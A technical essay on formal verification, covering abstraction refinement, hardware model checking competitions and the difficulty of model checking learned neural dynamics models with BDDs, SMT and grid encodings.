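A three-bit version of the counter that adds 2 starts at 0 and runs through 2, 4 and 6 before it returns to 0. The bad state is 7. The first abstraction has two classes, {7} and all the other numbers. The checker finds a counterexample that goes from the large class to {7}, because 5 leads to 7. But the counter starts at 0, which leads to 2, so no real run follows this path.

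The refinement has to separate 0, where the real run is, from 5, which leads to the bad state. The other five numbers in the class can go on either side. If the checker separates even numbers from odd ones, the next check proves the property, because no even number leads to an odd one. If it only splits off 5, the next spurious counterexample goes through 3 and 5, and the one after that through 1, 3 and 5. The loop then needs three refinements, and a 32-bit version would need about two billion.

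On a finite system, the loop always ends, because each refinement splits a class and a class with one state can't be split. But, as in the example, it may end only after listing a large part of the system. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest classes is NP-hard when a state has many variables, so they use a faster method that finds a good split but not always the best one.

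They tested the loop on a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was designing. The model had about 500 latches, and neither of two leading BDD-based model checkers could verify it. Their tool simplified 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a previously unknown bug. However, Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design by hand, from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600, so the loop automated only the later part of the abstraction.

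On five smaller benchmarks, the gains were uneven. The time to check ten properties of a PCI bus model fell from 2,343 seconds to 546. On the three easiest benchmarks, the method saved at most a few seconds.

### Software

Predicate abstraction and bounded model checking made these methods practical for software. Emerson and colleagues explain that hardware was easier because a circuit description translates directly into an exact finite model, while a language such as C first needs a precise definition of what its programs do. Programs also have far more possible states than most circuits, and some have infinitely many. Predicate abstraction replaces a program with a finite one that tracks only whether certain conditions hold, such as "the driver holds the lock". Microsoft's SLAM project combined it with CEGAR to check device drivers. Bounded model checkers for C instead unwind each loop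 a fixed number of times and use a solver to find inputs that make an assertion fail. Researchers compare such tools every year in the international competition on software verification, and SV-COMP (2026) was the 15th.

### Hardware model checking in 2025 and 2026

The Hardware Model Checking Competition has compared tools since 2007. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) gives the results of the 13th edition, held in October 2025. Each tool had an hour per problem on a 16-core machine and could use up to 120 gigabytes of memory.

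| Type of problem | Problems | Winner | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, circuits described in bits | 330 | rIC3 | 274 |
| Liveness (something must keep happening), circuits described in bits | 264 | nuXmv | 220 |
| Safety, circuits described in words | 330 | rIC3 | 267 |
| Safety, circuits described in words, with memories | 310 | Pono | 165 |

The organisers first removed every problem that all the tools could solve within ten seconds, so these figures understate how well the tools would do on an average set of designs. Even so, 86 of the 594 problems described in bits and 171 of the 640 described in words were not solved by any tool. Designs with memories were the hardest group, and the winner solved only about half of them. This may be partly because only three teams competed there, compared with six in each of the other safety tracks.

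IC3 is now the leading algorithm for full proofs of safety. rIC3, a tool built around it, won two of the three gold medals in the previous edition of the Hardware Model Checking Competition (HWMCC, 2024). Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025) report that in that edition rIC3 overtook ABC, which had long been the strongest tool.

Tools that claim to have proved a safety property of a circuit described in bits must now also supply a certificate. The certificate is a second circuit that simulates the original and has an inductive property. A separate program can check the certificate with a SAT solver. Of the 992 certificates for proofs in 2025, nine were wrong.

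Many engineers still don't aim for a full proof. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe deep but incomplete bounded model checking as common practice in industry. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, this is because verifying even a small part of a circuit can take days or may never finish.

### Neural networks as certificates

Giacobbe and colleagues use neural networks to prove that something keeps happening in a circuit. One of their examples is a buffer that repeatedly fills up from 0 to 7 items and empties again. To prove that it always becomes full again, we can give each state a number that falls by one at each step until the buffer is full. The number is 14 right after the buffer has been full, 8 when it is empty and 1 when it is full again. Since the number can't fall forever, the buffer can't stay below full forever. A function that assigns such numbers is called a ranking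 function, and here a small neural network computes it.

The tool trains the network on random simulated steps until every step in the sample obeys the rule. The network could still be wrong about steps outside the sample, so the tool rounds the network's weights to integers and uses an SMT solver to search for any transition that breaks the rule. If the solver finds one, the tool adds it to the training data and repeats the training and the check. If the solver shows there are none, the network is a proof. The check needs only one copy of the transition relation, and the usual network has two hidden layers, with 8 and 5 units.

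The researchers tested the method on 194 problems made from ten standard hardware designs, with a limit of five hours each. It solved 180 of them, compared with 156 for a leading commercial tool, 117 for nuXmv and 57 for ABC. But on one design, a video controller, training got stuck and the method solved none of the ten versions, while the commercial tool solved all of them. The researchers chose the designs themselves and warn that the results may not carry over to others. Checking took longer than training on 97% of the problems, even though the networks were tiny.

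This line of research is growing. According to *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026), the 2026 call for papers explicitly added the use of AI in formal methods, including finding invariants, and the verification of AI systems. The conference received 224 submissions, many more than usual.

### Where the structure comes from

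The classical techniques all benefit from the way engineers build systems. Engineers use modules that exchange few signals, because people have to understand and test each module separately. They reuse the same part many times because that saves design work. They also let processes run at their own pace to avoid waiting.

| Technique | Structure it uses | Where this comes from in designed systems |
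|---|---|---|
| Binary decision diagrams | Little information passes between one group of variables and the rest | Local wiring, such as an adder whose bit positions share only a carry |
| Bounded model checking, k-induction, interpolation and IC3 | Constraints that each involve few variables, and either a short counterexample or a simple invariant | Local wiring, and modules that depend on only a few others |
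| Partial-order reduction | Independent actions that can happen in any order | Interleaving of processes that mostly use their own variables and queues |
| Symmetry reduction | Components that can swap places without changing the system's behaviour | Replication of processors, processes or memory cells |
| Abstraction | Details that do not affect the property | Modules unrelated to the property, and registers that only store or pass on data |

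## What does a learned dynamics model look like to a model checker?

The classical techniques use structure that engineers put into their designs, but nobody designs the inner workings of a learned dynamics model that way. Researchers choose the size and shape of a neural network, and a training program adjusts its weights until the network predicts the next state well on recorded data. The trained network is a function f, and the transition relation T(s, s′) is true exactly when s′ = f(s, a) for some permitted action a.

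The network computes f in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Take a model of a water tank with a pump. The state s is the water level, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and a is 1 if the pump is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose training has produced a network with two ReLU units:

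f(s, a) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), where x = s + 0.3a − 0.1

In each step, the tank's level rises by 0.2 if the pump is on and falls by 0.1 if it is off, but stays between 0 and 1. The pump may run only while the level is below 0.5. The tank starts at 0.3, and the bad states are levels of 0.75 or more. The tank is safe, because a step with the pump on ends below 0.7 and a step with the pump off never raises the level. A model checker has to establish this from the network's weights.

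### Three encodings

A computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so a network running on it is a finite system. Quantised networks use very few bits, often eight per number. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes each layer as three operations on integers: a weighted sum, a bit shift that rounds the sum down, and a limit that keeps the result between 0 and a maximum. An SMT solver can reason about these operations bit by bit. The sums need more bits than their inputs, up to 22 bits for 32 eight-bit inputs. In a binarised network, every weight has only one bit, and a SAT solver can handle networks of a decent size, but few people use them in practice.

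This encoding describes the network as it runs. If we round the tank's weights to the nearest quarter, 0.1 becomes 0 and the level never falls. Henzinger and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that made the floating-point version of a network give wrong answers, even though a verifier had proved the network robust over the real numbers.

**Real numbers.** The second encoding ignores rounding. A unit that computes y = max(0, x) is in one of two phases, on (x ≥ 0 and y = x) or off (x ≤ 0 and y = 0). Once we fix the phase of every unit, f is linear, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether any input with those phases leads to a bad output. The solver therefore has to search through the phases, much as a SAT solver searches through truth values.

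The tank's two units have four combinations of phases, but the second unit can't be on while the first is off, so f has three linear pieces. Bounds on the inputs can remove more cases. Since the pump runs only below 0.5, x stays below 0.9 and the second unit is always off. A unit is called unstable if the bounds don't determine its phase. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of an exact description of the reachable set grows in proportion to the total number of unstable units over all time steps. But each unstable unit adds a yes-or-no choice, which can double the number of cases.

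**A grid.** The third encoding divides the states into cells and treats each cell as a single abstract state. For each cell and action, a program computes bounds on the network's outputs and adds a transition to every cell that those bounds touch. The result is a sound abstraction with finitely many states. With four cells, the tank looks like this:

| Cell | Next levels, pump on | Next levels, pump off | Cells that can follow |
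|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.15 | A, B |
| B: 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.7 | 0.15 to 0.4 | A, B, C |
| C: 0.5 to 0.75 | not permitted | 0.4 to 0.65 | B, C |

No cell leads to the top one, which contains the bad states, so the tank is safe. The proof fails with three equal cells. The middle cell runs from 0.33 to 0.67, and a step from it with the pump on can end at almost 0.7, in the top cell. That cell also contains the bad states, so the checker reports a spurious counterexample.

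The three encodings give very different counts for a somewhat larger model. Suppose a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units predicts the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. The state has four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn), and there are two actions.

| Encoding | What the checker counts | Tank | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 8 bits per number | States | 256 | 2³², about 4.3 billion |
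| Real numbers | Linear pieces (the states are infinite in number) | 3 | At most 3.4 billion |
| Grid | Cells | 4 | 100 million, with 100 intervals per number |

The 64 units have 2⁶⁴ combinations of phases, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but most of them can't occur. Each unit in the first layer divides the four-dimensional state space along a flat boundary, and 32 such boundaries create at most 41,449 regions. The second layer can divide each region into at most 41,449 parts, so each action has at most about 1.7 billion pieces.

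The grid is the easiest encoding to understand and the first to become impractical. The computing resources it needs typically grow exponentially with the number of state and input variables (Samari, Abate and colleagues, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, 2026). TD-MPC2, a learned model for control tasks, has a latent state (a compressed internal description of the situation) of 512 numbers, according to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026). Even with two intervals per number, a grid over that state would have 2⁵¹² cells, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

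### Fewer states than a 1991 circuit

Some latent states are partly discrete, which makes them look more like the state of a circuit. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is an agent that learns to act by practising inside its own learned model of the environment. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) gives the model's equations, in which the state has a deterministic part h and a discrete part z. At each step, the network computes the new h from the old h, the old z and the action, then draws the new z at random from a distribution that depends on the new h.

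*Understanding the limits of latent world models* uses a version with 1,024 dimensions for z and 512 for h. The size of z is consistent with 32 variables that each have 32 possible values, with one dimension per value, in which case z would have 32³² possible values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. In 1991, BDD-based checkers handled pipeline circuits with more than 10¹⁰⁰ states, so the number of discrete values can't be the obstacle to model checking.

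The deterministic part is much larger. If each of the 512 numbers in h takes 32 bits, h has 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10⁴⁹³², which is more than any of the hardware records. Here too, how each part of the next state depends on the current one matters much more than this count, as the lock with the extra register showed.

The random choice of z causes a separate problem. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every discrete distribution, so each value in a 32-value distribution has a probability of at least 1 in 3,200. A checker that counts every possible outcome as a successor would have to let all 10⁴⁸ values of z follow every state, and it could prove almost nothing. To prove more, a checker has to follow only the most likely value, ignore values whose probability is below some threshold, or compute probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

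Newer models may have no discrete part. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), compresses video frames into continuous representations, so the count of 32³² does not apply to it.

### Learned models, neural controllers and neural abstractions

In the tank example, the network predicts the level and a hand-written rule limits the pump. In most published work on neural networks in a feedback loop, a network called a neural controller instead chooses the actions, and equations written by engineers describe how the system responds. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) mentions the great interest in verifying systems with neural controllers.

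Results about controllers do not automatically carry over to learned dynamics models. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call step-wise verification the most mature approach. It checks one decision at a time, for example that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Only three of the methods in their comparison cover several steps. To treat multi-step safety as a reachability problem, a verifier needs known dynamics or a conservative approximation of them. A learned dynamics model is itself a neural network, often with many more inputs than a controller.

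The bad states are also harder to define. For a controller, "the robot touches the wall" is a condition on positions, which are part of the state. A latent state has no labelled positions, so someone has to specify which combinations of 512 numbers mean that the robot is touching the wall. This usually takes another network, which can also make mistakes.

The term "neural abstraction" can cause a similar confusion. It might suggest a simplified model of a neural network, but in Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, the network is the simplified model. The system to verify is a known equation ẋ = f(x), which gives the rate of change of the state x. The method trains a ReLU network N to imitate f, and an SMT solver searches the whole region of interest for a point where the two differ by more than a chosen bound ε. If the solver finds one, the method adds it to the training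 data and starts again. If there is none, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of

ẋ = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where d is an error that can take any value within the bound. A safety proof for this model therefore holds for the original. Abate and colleagues found that the approach performs about as well as Flow*, an established verification tool, and that it also works on some equations that Flow* can't handle. Edwards and colleagues extended it to systems whose equation is itself a neural network, so a simpler network can stand in for a complicated one.

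The solver can only certify ε because it has a formula for f. A real tank or warehouse has no formula to compare the network with, and a proof about the model applies to the real system only up to the model's error. Suppose that the real level stays within 0.05 of the network's prediction at every step. A step with the pump on then ends below 0.75. A step with it off can raise the level only if the tank is almost empty, and then to 0.05 at most, so the real tank is safe forever. With an error of 0.06, it might not be. According to Samari and colleagues, the mismatch between a model built from data and the true system remains difficult to quantify. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the model's training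 data did not include the forklifts that drive there. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, make the same point about formal checks on robots, whose guarantees are only as good as the assumptions about the task, the state and the dynamics.

### How much structure is missing?

A trained network has only part of the structure that the classical techniques need, so the four kinds of structure have to be considered separately.

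The network computes every part of the next state at once, as a synchronous circuit does, so partial-order reduction does not help. But BDDs and SAT solvers work well on many synchronous circuits.

Dense dependence is a bigger difference. In the PowerPC circuits, between 23 and 150 latches could affect the property. In a fully connected layer, every output has a weight for every input, and training rarely makes a weight exactly 0. In the usual simulation of a pole on a cart, the cart's next position depends only on its current position and speed. A network trained on that simulation will probably let the pole's angle affect the position slightly. The effect may be too small to matter, but a checker can't drop the angle without first proving a bound on its influence.

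Designers can build some separation into a network, as in DreamerV3's Block GRU, a recurrent layer whose weights are divided into blocks. But the distribution of z can depend on all of h, and the next h can depend on all of z, so information can still spread between any two parts of the state within a few steps. Delgrange wants world models made of reusable parts, each with a measured error, and cites research on modular models as a sign that this is possible. His paper is a research agenda and does not measure how modular ordinary trained models are. Unless someone has measured this for the model in question, a checker has to assume that every part of the state depends on every other part.

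Networks also do arithmetic where a circuit such as a bus arbiter has control logic. This arithmetic is relatively simple in a ReLU network, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight. Bryant's lower bound for BDDs concerns the product of two variables, so it doesn't apply directly. But a GRU multiplies computed values by one another, and so does the attention mechanism in Dreamer 4's transformer. DreamerV3 also uses the SiLU function, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth curve with no on and off phases. A verifier for linear formulas has to enclose such a curve between straight lines, which is sound but allows outputs that the network never produces.

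Some evidence suggests that trained networks contain structure that solvers can exploit. Henzinger and colleagues checked whether small changes to an image could change the answer of a digit classifier with 52,650 weights and constants, stored in six bits each. Their method first computes an interval for each unit and removes the cases that cannot occur. It solved 318 of 391 problems, but only 88 without this simplification. The method also exploited repeated patterns in the weights, for example by computing 6x as twice 3x, but it still solved 316 problems without this step. So the useful regularity was that many units keep the same phase across a small set of inputs. Fewer units do so as the set grows. When each pixel could change by one step, the method solved all 99 problems, and with four steps it solved 54 of 97. Each problem also involved only a single evaluation of a classifier. The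 reachable set of a dynamics model may cover far more inputs, leaving fewer units with a fixed phase.

A learned model usually preserves a system's symmetries only approximately. Suppose a network learns the behaviour of two identical tanks and predicts that one drains by 0.1 per step and the other by 0.1003. Swapping the tanks is then no longer an automorphism, because swapping them before a step gives a slightly different state from swapping them after it. In any network, reordering the units within a hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves f exactly unchanged, but this symmetry maps every state to itself, so it does not reduce the number of states to check.

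### What the hardness results cover

Several theorems show that verifying neural networks is hard, but they concern different problems, and people often cite them without their conditions. The main distinction is between evaluating a network once and running it repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input.

For a single evaluation of the network, the basic problem is whether some input satisfying given linear constraints produces an output satisfying others. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. It is in NP because, once we know which units are active, a linear program can check the remaining constraints in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because ReLU units can act as logic gates, so a network can evaluate any SAT formula. If x and y are 0 or 1, max(0,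 x + y − 1) is "x and y", and max(0, 1 − x) is "not x".

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which suggests that rounding makes the problem harder. Their proof uses very wide numbers to encode formulas with "for every" and "there is". One such formula is "for every bit u there is a bit e that differs from u". The network's output for u is always 01, which lists the two values of u. Its output for e can be any two bits, depending on the input. The specification requires the two outputs to differ in every bit, so the output for e must be 10, which lists the right choice of e for u = 0 and for u = 1. With n variables under "for every", the numbers need 2ⁿ bits, but writing that width in the problem description takes only about n binary digits.

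The PSPACE result depends on the specification comparing outputs bit by bit and on the bit width being part of the input, written in binary. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers when both conditions hold, and NP-complete if either is missing. Henzinger and colleagues had already noted that their specification language is more expressive than most practical properties require. The PSPACE result does not apply to a network that already runs with eight-bit numbers, because its bit width is fixed.

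Running a network repeatedly is harder, because over the real numbers a state can store unlimited information. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has an unlimited tape, and no program can decide in general whether such a machine ever stops. Two stacks can hold the parts of the tape on either side of the machine's current position, and a single number s can hold a stack. Write the stack as digits in base 4 after the point, with 1 for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375. ReLU units can read the top symbol and remove it:

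- top = max(0, 4s − 2) − max(0, 4s − 3)
- s′ = 4s − 2·top − 1

Here top is 1 and s′ is 0.4375, which is 0.13 in base 4 and encodes the stack 0, 1. Because the encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top always has a value below 0.5, and one with 1 on top has a value of at least 0.75. This gap lets a continuous function tell them apart.

ReLU networks are continuous, while many results about piecewise-affine maps, which apply a different linear rule in each region, allow jumps between regions. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (1994) that iterated piecewise-linear maps in two dimensions can carry out any computation. According to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023), the one-dimensional case is still open, even for maps with only two pieces.

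Two newer results cover ReLU networks directly. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for systems with a ReLU controller, even if the weights are whole numbers, there is a single initial state and the controlled system is trivial. The result also matters for learned models because the network alone determines what happens when the controlled system is trivial. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that reachability over an unlimited number of steps is also undecidable for networks with only four units per layer whose input and output are each four numbers between 0 and 1.

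| Problem | Conditions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | Real numbers or a given number format, linear constraints | NP-complete |
| One evaluation | Fixed-point numbers with the width as a binary input, bit-by-bit specification | PSPACE-complete |
| At most t steps | Real numbers, t no larger than the length of the input | NP-complete |
| At most t steps | Real numbers, t written in binary | NEXP-complete (solutions can be exponentially long) |
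| Any number of steps | Real numbers | Undecidable |
| Any number of steps | States with a fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete |

The last two rows show how much the encoding matters. A stack with a hundred symbols needs 200 bits, so the construction soon exceeds a real computer's precision and fails. *On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (2016) proves that a version of the problem with bounded precision is PSPACE-complete for continuous piecewise-affine maps, as reachability is for circuits. In the worst case, then, a quantised learned model is as hard to verify as a circuit and no harder, since ReLU units can reproduce every gate of a circuit.

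## Can binary decision diagrams hold a neural transition relation?

A neural network that runs on a fixed number of bits is a Boolean function of those bits, so a BDD can represent it exactly. The difficulty is the size of the diagram. A single neuron usually has a diagram of manageable size, as do some networks whose units each take only a few inputs. For fully connected networks, the diagram can be almost as large as a list of all the inputs it covers. Dynamics models add a further difficulty because they have to run for many steps.

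### One neuron

The simplest kind of neuron has inputs that are 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose it has six inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 3. The BDD tests the inputs one at a time, and only the number of 1s found so far matters. Paths that reach the same level with the same count can share a node. The count is always between 0 and 6, so no level needs more than seven nodes. The reduced diagram has 12 tests, compared with 63 in the full decision tree.

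If the weights differ, the diagram has to track partial sums instead of counts. *A New Look at BDDs for Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2014) works through the constraint 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ ≤ 6. A neuron with these weights and a threshold of 7 computes the opposite of this constraint, so its diagram has the same size. After the first two inputs, the partial sum is 0, 2, 3 or 5, so x₃ has to contribute at least 7, 5, 4 or 2 respectively for the neuron to output 1. It can't contribute 7, because its weight is 5. In the other three cases, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when x₃ is 1, so these cases share a node. If x₁ is 1, x₂ makes no difference, so the diagram doesn't test x₂ on that side and has only three tests in total.

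Large weights therefore don't always lead to a large diagram. The constraints 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ ≤ 5 and 30001x₁ + 19999x₂ + 39998x₃ ≤ 50007 have the same BDD, because the same inputs satisfy both.

Large weights allow many different partial sums. With weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs has its own sum. No level of the diagram gets that wide, because halfway down, the tested inputs have only 2^(n/2) combinations of values, and below that point, the untested inputs have so few possible totals that many partial sums leave the same function. This limit still allows about 10¹⁵ nodes on one level for a neuron with 100 inputs.

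*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives a much lower bound on the diagram's size when the weights are whole numbers. Fixing some of the inputs leaves a smaller neuron with the remaining weights and a new threshold. If W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, at most 2W thresholds matter at each level, so the diagram has on the order of n · W nodes. This bound is called pseudo-polynomial because it is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them.

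For example, the partial sums of a neuron with 512 binary inputs and eight-bit weights take at most 65,537 values, so its diagram has at most about 34 million tests. If each input also has eight bits, it becomes eight binary inputs with weights w, 2w, 4w and so on, and the limit rises to about 68 billion.

Shi and colleagues tested how weight precision affects a single neuron that classifies 16 × 16 black-and-white images of digits as 0 or 1. The neuron was right about 97.8% of the time with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. Its binary decision diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

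Some neurons have no small diagram in any variable order. *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, 1994) gives an example with n = k² inputs arranged in a square. The input in row i and column j has weight 2^(i−1) + 2^(j+k−1), and the threshold is half the sum of all the weights. In every variable order, some level of the BDD has at least 2^(k/2) nodes. This lower bound is only 256 nodes for 256 inputs, but about 4.3 billion for 4,096 inputs. The weights in the larger example need 128 bits, and by the upper bound above, a neuron with 4,096 binary inputs and eight-bit weights can't have a level that wide.

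The variable order can also greatly affect a BDD's width. Hosaka et al. describe a second neuron in which each of the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on occurs twice. The BDD's width is 2^(n/2) if it tests all the weights once before repeating any, but constant if equal weights are next to each other in the order.

*Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) avoids choosing an input order by using diagrams that can test the same input more than once. A neuron has a small diagram if its margin is large, meaning that its weighted sum never comes close to the threshold. But building the diagram requires going through all 2ⁿ combinations of the neuron's n inputs, so the method suits only neurons with few inputs.

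### From one neuron to a network

Most experiments with BDDs have used binarised neural networks, in which every weight and every unit's output is +1 or −1. A unit outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its n inputs have the same sign as their weights. It is therefore a counting neuron, and with 100 inputs its diagram has at most 2,550 tests.

Sharing nodes becomes difficult when a hundred of these units read the same inputs, because each unit has its own pattern of signs and needs its own count. In a diagram for the whole layer, two combinations of tested inputs can share a node only if the difference between them doesn't matter to any unit. Halfway through the inputs, few combinations meet this condition. McMillan's bound on BDD size is exponential in the number of wires that cross a cut through the circuit, so it gives no useful limit for a layer like this.

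Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, built such diagrams for twelve binarised networks that recognise handwritten digits. They shrank most of the images to between 9 and 100 pixels, and gave each run eight hours on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. For the five networks with the fewest inputs, they tried to cover every possible image:

| Pixels, then units per layer | Accuracy | Time | BDD nodes |
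|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 20, 10 | 12% | about 0 seconds | 288 |
| 16, 32, 10 | 29% | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16, 64, 32, 10 | 25% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36, 15, 10, 10 | 27% | 3 hours | 153 million |
| 64, 10, 10 | 49% | unfinished | – |

Guessing among the ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. None of the four networks the tool could handle in full was much use as a classifier.

The tool did better when it covered only the images that differ from a given one in a few pixels. For eight larger networks and ten starting images, it finished every case with up to four changed pixels, 75 of 80 cases with five, and 48 of 80 with six. The results for a network with 100 pixels, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs show how quickly the diagrams grow:

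| Pixels that may change | Images covered | Average number of BDD nodes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5,295 | 0.65 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 106,754 | 23 seconds |
| 4 | about 4.1 million | 1.6 million | 11 minutes |
| 5 | about 79 million | 16 million | 4.8 hours (one of ten runs timed out) |
| 6 | about 1.3 billion | all ten runs ran out of memory | – |

A BDD for the set of images with up to five changed pixels needs only 570 decision nodes. Once the network is included, the diagrams hold about one node for every five images. In the pipeline experiment, by contrast, a 42,000-node transition relation was enough for a circuit with about 6 × 10²⁰ reachable states.

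The width of the layers matters more than the number of inputs. Two of the networks take full 784-pixel images and differ only in their first hidden layer, which has 30 units in one and 50 in the other. With five changed pixels, the narrower network took 12 seconds and the wider one took 403. With six, the narrower network needed only 2.9 million nodes to cover about 3 × 10¹⁴ images. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the number of units per layer is probably the main factor.

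A finished diagram provides information that a yes-or-no check can't. For example, we can use it to count exactly how many images in the region the network gets wrong, in time proportional to the diagram's size. Zhang and colleagues compared their tool, BDD4BNN, with NPAQ, which estimates this number with a SAT-based method. BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster, and only 89 of NPAQ's 115 estimates were within NPAQ's allowed error.

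Shi and colleagues represented the answers of networks that tell two digits apart on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, using sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a generalisation of BDDs that can be exponentially smaller. A network that separates 0 from 1 with 98.7% accuracy needed only 5,900 nodes. Two networks that separate 1 from 2 needed 1,298 and 203 nodes. These two networks were about equally accurate, but on average over all images, changing the first network's answer required changing 11.8 pixels, while changing the second's required only 3.6.

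The wiring of the networks explains these results, which are otherwise surprising because BDD4BNN failed on a 64-pixel network. Shi and colleagues used convolutional networks, in which each first-layer unit reads a 3 × 3 patch of pixels and each second-layer unit reads a 2 × 2 patch of the first layer's output. Their networks also had one output with two possible answers instead of ten outputs. Tang and colleagues made the method more efficient on ten similar networks. Their circuits had 1,595 to 4,963 gates, compared with 3,994 to 6,049 for the exact method of Shi and colleagues.

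Later tools have mostly moved away from diagrams. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming, and argues that diagram-based methods can hardly be extended to networks with several bits per number. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, also use an optimisation solver, and test it on a digit classifier and an aircraft collision avoidance controller. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) answers yes-or-no and counting questions, and produces a proof of each answer that a separate program can check. It reports the best results so far among methods that produce such proofs. The paper notes that methods based on abstraction and on bounds for each unit scale to much larger networks, but that such tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in the annual verification competitions.

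### Running the network repeatedly

All these experiments evaluate a network once. In a dynamics model, the output becomes the next input, so a BDD-based search must compute the image of a set of states at every step. BDD4BNN already does most of this computation. For each layer, it conjoins the diagrams of all the units, then removes the layer's input variables, which gives the set of values that the next layer can receive.

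For circuits, early quantification makes this step tractable by removing current-state variables while the checker is still conjoining the parts of the transition relation. In a fully connected layer, every part depends on every input, so the checker can't remove any input until it has conjoined the last part, whatever order it uses.

Splitting the relation still saves storage. For a binarised layer with 100 inputs and 100 units, the hundred separate diagrams have at most 255,000 tests in total, which is easy to store. But the checker can't use the relation without building something close to the combined diagram.

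Even if the checker could compute the image with little computation, the image of a simple set may not be simple. Suppose a state consists of a k × k square of bits and one extra bit for each row and each column. The next state keeps the square and sets each extra bit to 1 if its row or column contains a 1, and to 0 otherwise. A threshold neuron with weights of 0 and 1 can compute each bit of the next state, and the neuron's diagram has at most k tests.

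If the search starts from the set of all states, the first diagram is just the leaf 1. After one step, the reachable states are those in which the extra bits match the square. This set has no small diagram. Fixing all the extra bits at 1 cannot make the diagram larger, and the remaining diagram must compute whether every row and every column contains a 1.

Under any variable order, there is a first point at which the diagram has tested bits from half of the rows or half of the columns. Suppose it is the rows. Each of these k/2 rows still has untested bits, which may all be 0, so the diagram has to record for each row whether it has already found a 1. This takes at least 2^(k/2) nodes. The row checks need few nodes if the square is tested row by row, but the column checks then need many, and no order keeps both small. With k = 64, the set of states after one step needs at least 2^32 nodes,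 or about 4.3 billion.

Nobody would train a network to do this, and the sets a real learned model produces may be more regular, but small weights and simple units don't guarantee that.

A search may also reach too few states to justify a BDD. A deterministic network maps each state to one next state per action, so with two actions, a set of states can at most double in size per step. If the search starts from a few states and ends early, an ordinary list can hold the result, and a graphics processor can compute the next states by running the network. A BDD is useful when the set is too large to list but still has a regular shape. A search that starts from a whole region of states produces large enough sets, but a fully connected layer tends to destroy their regularity.

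### Storing a grid

BDDs can still help if another method first works out from the network which cells of a grid can follow which. A BDD can then store these transitions. SCOTS, a tool that builds controllers for systems described by differential equations, stores its grids this way.

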